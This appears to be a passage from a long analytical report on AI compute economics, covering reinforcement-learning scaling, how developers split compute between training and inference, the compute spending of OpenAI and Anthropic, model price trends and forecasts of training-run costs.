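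Two further changes raised the ceiling by using more of the other kinds of compute. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Reinforcement learning therefore improves performance more when the base model is better and answers can be longer. These results come mostly from mathematics problems similar to those used in training, and the team says it didn't fully study how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

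### Ord's case against scaling reinforcement learning

Ord argues that extra compute helps much less in reinforcement learning than in inference. OpenAI's o1 announcement included charts of AIME scores rising with both kinds of compute. According to Ord, each chart covered a 100-fold increase in compute, but reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent, half the slope he found for inference. A gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Similarly, ten times the reinforcement-learning compute would give about the same gain as three times as many tokens at inference.

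A later OpenAI chart for o3 is roughly consistent, showing scores rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase. On several benchmarks, o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Ord makes the same comparison between o3 and GPT-5, but there he assumes the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

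His educated guess is that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would take 1,000 times as much inference compute or 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A 100-fold increase in pre-training compute is the typical difference between one numbered GPT model and the next.

Reinforcement learning could still improve models with little extra compute while it used only about 1 percent as much as pre-training, because increasing it tenfold raised the total by only about 9 percent. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI reached that point with Grok 4 and that other leading companies weren't far behind, so further gains would soon require much more compute.

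Epoch AI replied in February 2026, agreeing that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers productive, and that more inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do. But there are some tasks a model cannot do without further reinforcement learning, however much inference compute it uses, and comparing slopes on a single benchmark doesn't show this.

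Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from. Methods have probably also improved. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make reinforcement learning as effective as inference, so 100 times the compute would achieve what he says takes 10,000 times.

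The reply casts more doubt on Ord's exchange rate than on his argument about costs. Even with a steeper slope, large increases in reinforcement learning become expensive once it makes up much of the training budget. How soon that happens varies between companies. Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending around 5 percent as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and that Google had spent a smaller proportion on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Starting from 5 percent, a tenfold increase in post-training compute would raise total training compute by only 43 percent.

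The same analysts say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's pre-training, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. If they are right, post-training and the longer answers it allows kept OpenAI competitive for that long without a new base model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Ho and Berg considered it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead.

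### Newer evidence on the exchange rate

Newer models often need far fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 took about 5 million that December. The comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning, because the models differ in other ways too. GPT-5.2 also costs more per token. Still, a capability that requires long answers at first may soon require shorter ones.

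*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. It groups models by training compute and averages the best scores at each level of token use. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

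That 14-fold increase is within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it counts tokens instead of FLOP. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so each token takes less compute to generate. If the model had about a third as many parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies for a tenfold difference in training compute, the 14-fold increase in tokens would be only about a 4.5-fold increase in FLOP. The groups may also differ in their methods and release dates, so training compute may not explain the whole ratio.

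Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens in every half-year period he examined. On most benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, and they scored higher with the same number of tokens. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend.

A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day avoids some of the problems with his larger groups. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget he compared. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools. The larger model's advantage in using extra tokens was generally greater on harder benchmarks, which fits Snell and colleagues' finding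 that inference compute replaces training compute best on problems a small model can already sometimes solve.

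## How should a developer divide compute between training and use?

Smaller models take less compute to run, so the more use a developer expects, the more it gains from training a smaller model on more data. If training and inference compute can replace each other at a roughly steady rate, using similar amounts for each keeps total compute near its minimum. OpenAI and Anthropic have put between half and three-quarters of their compute spending into research and training, though in 2024 most of OpenAI's portion went to experiments rather than final training runs.

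### The least compute for a given quality

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss that a fixed training budget could buy. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round and fixed the loss, then looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life. If users run T tokens through the model, counting both what it reads and what it writes, the total is:

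6ND + 2NT

Suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent smaller. The loss due to limited size, A/N^α, rises slightly, and the developer has to add enough data to reduce the other term, B/D^β, by the same amount. The extra data needed, in percent, is:

r = (α × A/N^α) / (β × B/D^β)

The smaller model saves 1 percent of both the training and the running compute, while the extra data adds r percent to the training compute alone. Shrinking the model stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at:

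r = 1 + T/(3D)

With no users, r is 1, and the best split is the ordinary Chinchilla balance. Shrinking the model raises r, because limited size then adds more loss and less of the loss from limited data is left to remove. A larger T therefore means a smaller model and more data. Sardana and colleagues showed that no neat formula gives the best N for a chosen loss and T, so they solved the problem numerically.

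OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which provides a realistic basis for T. Ege Erdil used this figure in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The table shows the best way to reach Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 nats for a model that serves this many tokens a day, using the re-estimated constants. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

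| Time in service | Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Running compute | Total | Saving over Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 trillion | 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 6.0 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 2% |
| 3 months | 9 trillion | 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.6 | 6.4 | 14.0 | 24% |
| 1 year | 36 trillion | 26 billion | 7.2 trillion | 11.2 | 18.5 | 29.7 | 47% |

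For ten days of use, Chinchilla's own design is nearly as good as the best one. For a year, the best design uses almost twice Chinchilla's training compute on a model little more than a third of Chinchilla's size. Sardana and colleagues' examples, which rely on the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, follow the same pattern. If a developer wants the quality of a well-balanced model with 30 billion parameters and expects users to run 10 trillion tokens through it, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data saves 28 percent of the total compute for training and use.

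### How far overtraining can go

The last row of the table calls for about 280 training tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues had done little testing above 100. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across the whole range, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved as loss fell.

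However, long training helped less than the usual equation predicts. When the team fitted the equation only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the equation overestimated how much extra data would help in the longer runs. A developer who followed the last row of the table would probably need more than 7.2 trillion tokens or a slightly larger model.

A model may also be too small to reach the target loss with any amount of data. Harm de Vries had earlier estimated this minimum size at about 30 percent of the Chinchilla-optimal size. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for such a minimum, but a loss that keeps falling can still level off above the target. The equation implies a minimum, because the loss from limited size remains even with infinite data. With the re-estimated constants, the minimum size for reaching Chinchilla's loss is about 11 billion parameters.

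Counting FLOP also understates the case for small models, because chips use little of their capacity while a model generates text. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50 percent utilisation for training and 1 percent for generating text. At those rates, generating one token takes as much chip time as training on 17, before any savings from cheaper chips or lower precision. For a model of Chinchilla's quality serving 2 trillion tokens, the standard design uses only 1.3 percent more FLOP than the design that uses the least, but costs 36 percent more than the cheapest design. The 1 percent figure is pessimistic, since developers who serve many users at once can process their requests together and use more of each chip's capacity.

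Meta went much further than any row of the table. It trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Llama 2 on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the condition above, training on 15 trillion tokens minimises total compute if people run about 190 trillion tokens through the model, which would have taken OpenAI five years at its 2024 rate. This is a long extrapolation, and total compute was probably not Meta's only concern, since it released the model for others to run and a small model fits on cheaper hardware. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers now consistently choose smaller, more overtrained models than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends.

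All of these calculations assume that the developer has plenty of data and can predict demand before training starts. They also assume that two models of equal quality attract equal use, although users may prefer the smaller one because it answers faster.

### Erdil's case for equal spending

Overtraining is one way to trade training compute for inference compute. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one, or use more inference compute instead by generating many answers to each question. Erdil considered these techniques together and assumed that using ten times the training compute lets a developer cut inference compute tenfold at the same quality.

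Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. It could use 10 on each instead without users noticing a difference, and the total would fall from 101 to 20. Another tenfold increase in training compute, to 100, would reduce inference to 1 and bring the total back to 101. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

The rule also works for other exchange rates. If 1 percent more training compute allows an s percent cut in inference compute, the developer adds 1 percent to its training bill and saves s percent of its inference bill. It should therefore keep adding training compute until the training bill is s times the inference bill. Training's share of the total is then s/(1 + s).

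| Cut in inference compute for 1% more training compute | Training's best share |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |

Giving one side ten times as much compute as the other would make sense only if the exchange rate were very uneven. Villalobos and Atkinson roughly estimate that, for most language tasks, a tenfold saving on one side requires 10 to 100 times as much compute on the other. These rates correspond to values of s between 0.5 and 2, so training should get between a third and two-thirds of the total compute.

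The argument gives a much stronger reason to avoid extreme splits than to prefer one moderate split over another. If s is 1, a two-to-one split between training and use, in either direction, takes only 6 percent more compute than necessary, while a ten-to-one split takes 74 percent more.

### What moves the split

If the exchange rate between training compute and compute per answer is steady, demand doesn't affect the shares of compute that go to training and use. If a developer that spends 10 units on each gets 100 times as many users, it can increase training compute tenfold and cut the compute per answer tenfold. Training and use then take 100 units each.

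In practice, the rate gets worse the further a developer pushes any one technique. In the first row of the overtraining table, 1 percent more training compute allows a model about 5 percent smaller, and training takes 84 percent of total compute. In the last row, the same increase allows a model only 0.6 percent smaller, and training takes 38 percent. Keeping a model in service longer has the same effect as adding daily users, because both raise T.

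Erdil thinks his conclusion would most plausibly fail if developers ran out of ways to reduce inference compute by using more compute in training. If demand kept growing after that, inference would use most of the compute, though new techniques could postpone this. Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023 that running a model over its lifetime often takes far more compute than training it, which suggests that some developers were already past the point of equality or hadn't tried to reach it.

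Erdil leaves out several smaller effects. Compute used later is cheaper, because chips improve and because money spent later costs a company less than money spent today. The same spending therefore buys more FLOP for inference than for training. Developers must also guess how popular a model will be, and a developer that guesses too low will end up with a model that is too expensive to run.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

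The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on reports by The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference, based partly on projections for the last months of the year. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion.

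Epoch AI then made its own estimate of the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it used satellite images of the data centre and the likely length of the run, and for the other models it used rough estimates of training compute. It put the total for models released around that time at about $0.5 billion, or 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. Inference accounted for 26 percent, and experiments, unreleased models and other research for about 66 percent.

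Whether OpenAI was near Erdil's equal split depends on how its spending on experiments is counted. It spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but nearly three times as much on all research and training as on inference. Erdil's rule compares everything spent on improving a model with everything spent on running it, so experiments should count as training. But many experiments also improve later models, so their full cost shouldn't be assigned to the current one.

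Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used documents from the stock-market listings of two smaller Chinese companies. They found that final runs took about 23 percent of research and training spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs, which fits the figure for MiniMax but not the one for Z.ai. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

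Sources disagree about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that the split between research and inference was roughly even. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion recorded as research and development and $6.0 billion recorded as cost of revenue, a ratio of 64 to 36. Zitron believes the larger sum was mostly for training, but this is an inference, and these payments exclude the chips OpenAI rented from other companies.

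Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it published in October 2026 before its planned stock-market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware calculated from other lines in the accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of this spending, down from 44 percent, and free access took at most another 7 percent.

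| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | Press reports of investor documents, adjusted by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | 64% | 36% | Audited accounts, published by Zitron |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% | Company filing, estimated by Tom's Hardware |
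| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% | Company filing, estimated by Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic says that all its work draws on one shared pool of chips and that customers wanted more compute than it had. It could have sold more but kept about two-thirds of its compute for research, training and its own use.

These figures leave out the compute that cloud companies use to run the same models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that including it would add roughly 25 percent to each company's total. All of the added compute is for inference, so an even split at OpenAI would become 40 percent research and training and 60 percent inference, and Anthropic's share for research and training would fall from 66 percent to about 53 percent.

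Fast growth pushes annual accounts the other way, toward training, because a developer runs models it has already trained while training larger ones for later. Suppose that each model uses equal compute for training and inference over its lifetime, that the midpoint of its use comes half a year after the midpoint of its training, and that compute grows 4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Training then uses twice as much compute as inference at any given time, which gives a split of 67 to 33 in the annual accounts. Most of the splits in the table could therefore come from companies that follow Erdil's rule exactly.

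Outsiders don't even know the total compute available to the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as recommendation systems, and Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers.

### When training consists of running the model

Companies record spending by purpose, while FLOP formulas distinguish between running a model and adjusting its weights. The two divisions used to nearly match, but much of what companies now record as research and training spending goes to running models.

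Training includes inference mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate an answer before it can be rewarded. For a model with N parameters, generating each token takes 2N FLOP, and learning from it takes another 6N. If the developer trains on every answer, generation takes a quarter of the compute. But if the model attempts each problem eight times and the developer trains on only one attempt of similar length, generation takes 16N out of 22N, or 73 percent. Its share of chip time is even higher. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips at no more than half the utilisation of pre-training, because so much of it is inference.

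When one model writes synthetic training data for another, companies count the cost as research, although the first model is doing the same thing it does for customers. The same is true of running the teacher model in distillation. Tom's Hardware also counts Anthropic's internal use of Claude as research, including any work Claude does on developing new models.

A developer planning a model should therefore include in T the tokens it will generate for its own use. Ruiloba Portilla points out that reducing the compute needed for inference also reduces the compute needed to produce the worked reasoning that developers use in post-training. Suppose a model will serve 9 trillion tokens to customers and generate another 27 trillion as synthetic data for its successors and for internal research agents. Counting all 36 trillion tokens lowers the best size for matching Chinchilla's quality from 35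 billion parameters to 26 billion. The company would record three-quarters of those tokens as research and development, even though producing them is all inference.

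## Is it becoming cheaper or dearer to use capable models?

Any given level of capability becomes much cheaper to use each year, but the best model tends to cost more to run than the previous year's best. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), using prices up to November 2025, estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model rises 3- to 18-fold.

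Both can be true because they describe different models. Suppose this year's best model costs $1 per task. Each year's best model costs three times as much as the last, and the cost of matching any of them then falls fivefold a year:

| Capability | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of year 0 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Best model of year 1 | | $3.00 | $0.60 |
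| Best model of year 2 | | | $9.00 |

Costs fall along every row, but someone who always uses the newest model pays nine times as much after two years.

### The falling price of a token

Companies usually price language models per million tokens. Epoch AI used six benchmarks to measure how fast the price of a given level of performance fell. It took the score of a well-known model as a threshold, listed each later model that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the prices. To match GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a user paid $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. On the fitted line, the price falls 40-fold a year.

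Across all the thresholds, the rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The yearly rates in this table come from Epoch AI's fitted prices:

| Benchmark | Model to match | Period | Price per million tokens | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3 | Nov 2021 – Oct 2024 | $60.00 to $0.07 | 12-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 – Oct 2024 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 9-fold |
| MMLU | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Feb 2025 | $37.50 to $0.18 | 16-fold |
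| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 40-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 – Dec 2024 | $15.00 to $0.12 | 47-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 – Feb 2025 | $6.00 to $0.18 | 250-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | May 2024 – Dec 2024 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 900-fold |

The measured rate of price decline depends on the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 fell 2.5 times as fast on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU. The starting date matters more, and the two fastest rates in the table are both measured from mid-2024 over less than eight months. The 900-fold annual rate is extrapolated from a 60-fold fall over seven months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

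These figures also ignore how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI said in its February 2026 reply to Toby Ord that its price data aren't ideal for judging the cost of newer models, because they don't account for reasoning models. It added that the data are probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning models to benchmarks.

### Pricing a whole benchmark run

Hans Gundlach's team avoided this problem by calculating what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, found in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. At the same price per token, a model that writes ten times as many tokens therefore costs ten times as much.

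The team then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(price of the run) = constant + b × log-odds(score) + c × date

Here c is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main results cover only cost-efficient models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. A separate analysis covers open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so providers have to compete on price and can't charge much more than their costs.

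| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models | The same, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 | Too few models | Too few models |

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, had only 13 usable data points, so the interval around its estimated price trend includes a price rise. How fast prices fall also depends on capability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

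### What is left for algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference between the trends for all models and for open-weight models to competition, which reduces profit margins. For hardware, they use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30 percent a year, or about 1.4-fold. Dividing the open-weight trend by 1.4 leaves about 3-fold a year for better algorithms, a term that here includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

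The competition step is the weakest. If it is right, shrinking margins cut prices 2.5-fold a year on the mock AIME but hardly at all on GPQA Diamond, although the same companies sold many of the same models. Closed models may simply have improved faster at mathematics. The 3-fold rate also describes only the best deals. When the team included every open-weight model and adjusted for hardware, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond rose slightly over time, though the data would also fit a modest fall.

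This 3-fold rate matches the older estimate for training efficiency, but it measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation from ever better large models explains most of this rate. If so, each year's cheap models depend on someone having already paid for an expensive large one.

### Why the best models cost more to run

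The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price per token halves but a new model generates ten times as many tokens, each task costs five times as much. Reasoning models pushed costs up in this way. Gundlach and colleagues cite an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The estimated rise of 3- to 18-fold a year is based on the models that set a new record on each of the three benchmarks. There seem to have been only five to seven of them per benchmark, so the direction is more certain than the rate. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. Among cost-efficient models, yearly improvement would have been about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only 15 to 20 percent slower on the other two benchmarks. They suggest that reinforcement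 learning raised scores on those two without directly making the models more expensive to run.

For agents, the price per token is an even poorer guide. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for text that their systems have already processed and stored, known as cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the model set to low thinking effort:

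| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

An output token therefore costs about 50 times as much as a cached one. Price comparisons are often based on three input tokens for every output token and no caching. At Kimi K3's prices, the agent's average token costs only about a sixth of what that method gives. A change in the output price alone would affect half the agent's bill, although output is only a small fraction of its tokens.

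### A price index for AI

Economists face a similar problem with computers, which improve while their prices stay about the same. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied the economists' methods to the list prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. A simple index that follows each model's price fell by only 7 percent a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. This index misses the gain when a better model comes out at a similar price.

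To capture that gain, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores and used a regression to find how price changed at constant capability. This quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so the fall came entirely from better models.

A fall of 40 percent is 1.7-fold, far below the 5- to 10-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found. One reason is that Zhu's index covers all the models on sale for which he had benchmark scores, while theirs follows the best deals. But the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 still fell just 37 percent a year in Zhu's data. That threshold is low by 2026 standards, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell slowly at low capability. Prices may be falling faster for popular models. For 56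 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, a related index fell 7-fold when Zhu counted every listing equally and 22-fold when he weighted models by tokens used.

Zhu warns against using the result as a forecast. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, because DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of GPT-5 entered the data then. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. Starting the series one month later lowers the yearly fall from 40 to 35 percent. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52 percent, but Zhu collected that month's prices from a different source, and the median price change was zero among models priced in both July and August.

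The capability scale is another source of doubt. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show signs that developers trained on the questions. Leaving them out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them. The estimated fall in prices ranges from 29 to 59 percent a year, depending on whether those benchmarks are included and how Zhu handled errors in the capability estimates.

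Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the cost of finished tasks and now finds that the data don't establish any decline. His three estimates range from a fall of 38 percent a year to a more than twofold rise, and none is statistically distinguishable from no change. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. He also cites *The plunging price of thought*, a 2026 report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate tracks the cheapest combinations of model, reasoning setting and token budget, and Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models in those combinations, so his result doesn't contradict it.

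### Does the cost of longer answers last?

Ord argues that when models improve by giving longer answers, users have to pay for the extra tokens every time. Epoch AI agrees that a new capability can be expensive at first but expects the cost to fall quickly. Ord also compared the costs of models on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Epoch AI objects that all of those models were among the best when they were released, so the comparison couldn't show how cheap the same results later became.

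The cost of using a model at a given level of capability falls for several reasons. Developers get smaller models to match larger ones, engineers find ways to generate each token with less computation, and chips improve. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these savings together cut the cost 5- to 10-fold a year. If a complex piece of work cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it, it would cost $2,000 two years later at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one.

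The cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath fell about 3-fold between o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. The price per token roughly tripled, but the task still became cheaper because the number of tokens needed fell 8.6-fold.

A threefold fall in eight months is about 5-fold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's range. It supports Epoch AI's claim that the cost of a particular result doesn't stay high. But it involves only two models and one score, and neither model was necessarily the cheapest way to reach that score at the time. Epoch AI also concedes that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that models below some size may not work well as agents, however good their training.

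The same test leaves Ord's argument intact for people who need the newest capability, since the 27 percent was already within reach in April. How much this matters depends on the two rates. Suppose the cost of running the best model rises r-fold a year and the cost of matching it later falls f-fold a year. After s years, the model that was best in year t costs r^t / f^(s − t) times the original price. A user who can still pay only the original price can afford the model for which this equals 1:

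t = s × ln f / (ln f + ln r)

With f between 5 and 10 and r between 3 and 18, t is 36 to 68 percent of s. Someone on a fixed budget would therefore get better models every year, but these would improve at about a third to two-thirds of the frontier's pace and so fall further behind it. This fits the halved rate of progress on GPQA Diamond at constant prices. The smaller slowdown on the other two benchmarks suggests that users on a fixed budget may keep up better in mathematics and programming.

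A rising bill may also reflect larger tasks, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. METR measures the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In a separate analysis, Redwood finds that frontier models do tasks of this length for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. At that share, if a person's time costs $100 an hour, moving from one-hour to eight-hour tasks would raise the model's cost per task from $3 to $24, and the cost of the human work it replaces from $100 to $800.

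This can't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, because the questions on their benchmarks stayed the same. But it does suggest that the cost of running the best models isn't yet what limits their use for longer work. A shortage of chips could change that. Epoch AI expects that if current trends continue, scarce compute will drive up the price of the best models, especially for agents that handle a lot of text, and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

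## What will frontier models cost, and how does the division of spending change the forecast?

If recent trends continue, each year's largest training run will cost about 3.4 times as much as the previous year's, while the cost of training a model to match an existing one will fall about 4.5-fold a year. But final training runs are a small part of what the leading companies spend on compute, so a forecast of their total costs also has to include spending on experiments and serving users, which can grow at different rates.

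### How to price a training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten models with the most training compute at its release. Developers can reuse their chips after a training run, so the paper counts only the value the chips lost during each run, which is called the amortised cost.

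The team assumed that a chip loses value as newer ones offer more computation per dollar, at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year, which removes 28 percent of its value in the first year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly:

(chip-hours / 8,760) × value of one chip at the start × 0.32

Suppose a developer pays $20,000 for a chip, including its share of the servers and network, and starts training a year after the chip came out. The chip is then worth about $14,500, and using it for 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) costs about $1,070.

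Electricity comes on top and averaged 9 percent of the total. Chips made up 44 percent, and servers and networking nearly all the rest.

By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, more than any other model in the study. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, which is a better guide to how much money a newcomer would have to raise. The $40 million is a better guide to what one model adds to a company's costs.

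As a check, the team multiplied chip-hours by the price of renting chips from a cloud provider. This gave costs about twice as high, on average, as the amortised estimates. The team expected rental prices to overstate costs, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. But costs grew 2.5-fold a year at rental prices, almost the same as the 2.4-fold growth in amortised costs (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9).

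### Has the billion-dollar forecast come true?

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If the cost grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it reaches about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The interval around the growth rate gives a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would lead to $4.7 billion from the same starting point. The older rate may be low partly because it includes Google's TPUs, whose cost the team had to estimate because Google doesn't sell the chips. Excluding TPUs, costs grew about 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7.

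Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so checking the forecast relies partly on estimates. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would cost about $490 million. Amortised cost is usually about half the rental cost, which suggests roughly $250 million in July 2025. The 2.4-fold trend predicts about $310 million for that date, and the 3.5-fold trend predicts about $740 million.

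The largest runs of 2026 probably cost about $1 billion. At an assumed $4 an hour each, GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost $1 billion to rent for about 15 weeks. Their amortised cost would reach $1 billion after about 30 weeks. The length of the run isn't public, so the forecast looks about right at rental prices but could prove slightly early on the amortised basis it uses. Growth of 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's level would imply an amortised cost of $4.7 billion, enough to pay for more than two and a half years on those chips, so costs don't seem to have grown that fast. Epoch AI's rate describes a trend across many models, and that trend needn't pass through GPT-4.

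Cottier and colleagues also cite a more aggressive forecast from Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. His forecast seems to have been too early, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released around then cost about $0.5 billion in total.

### Dearer frontier, cheaper copies

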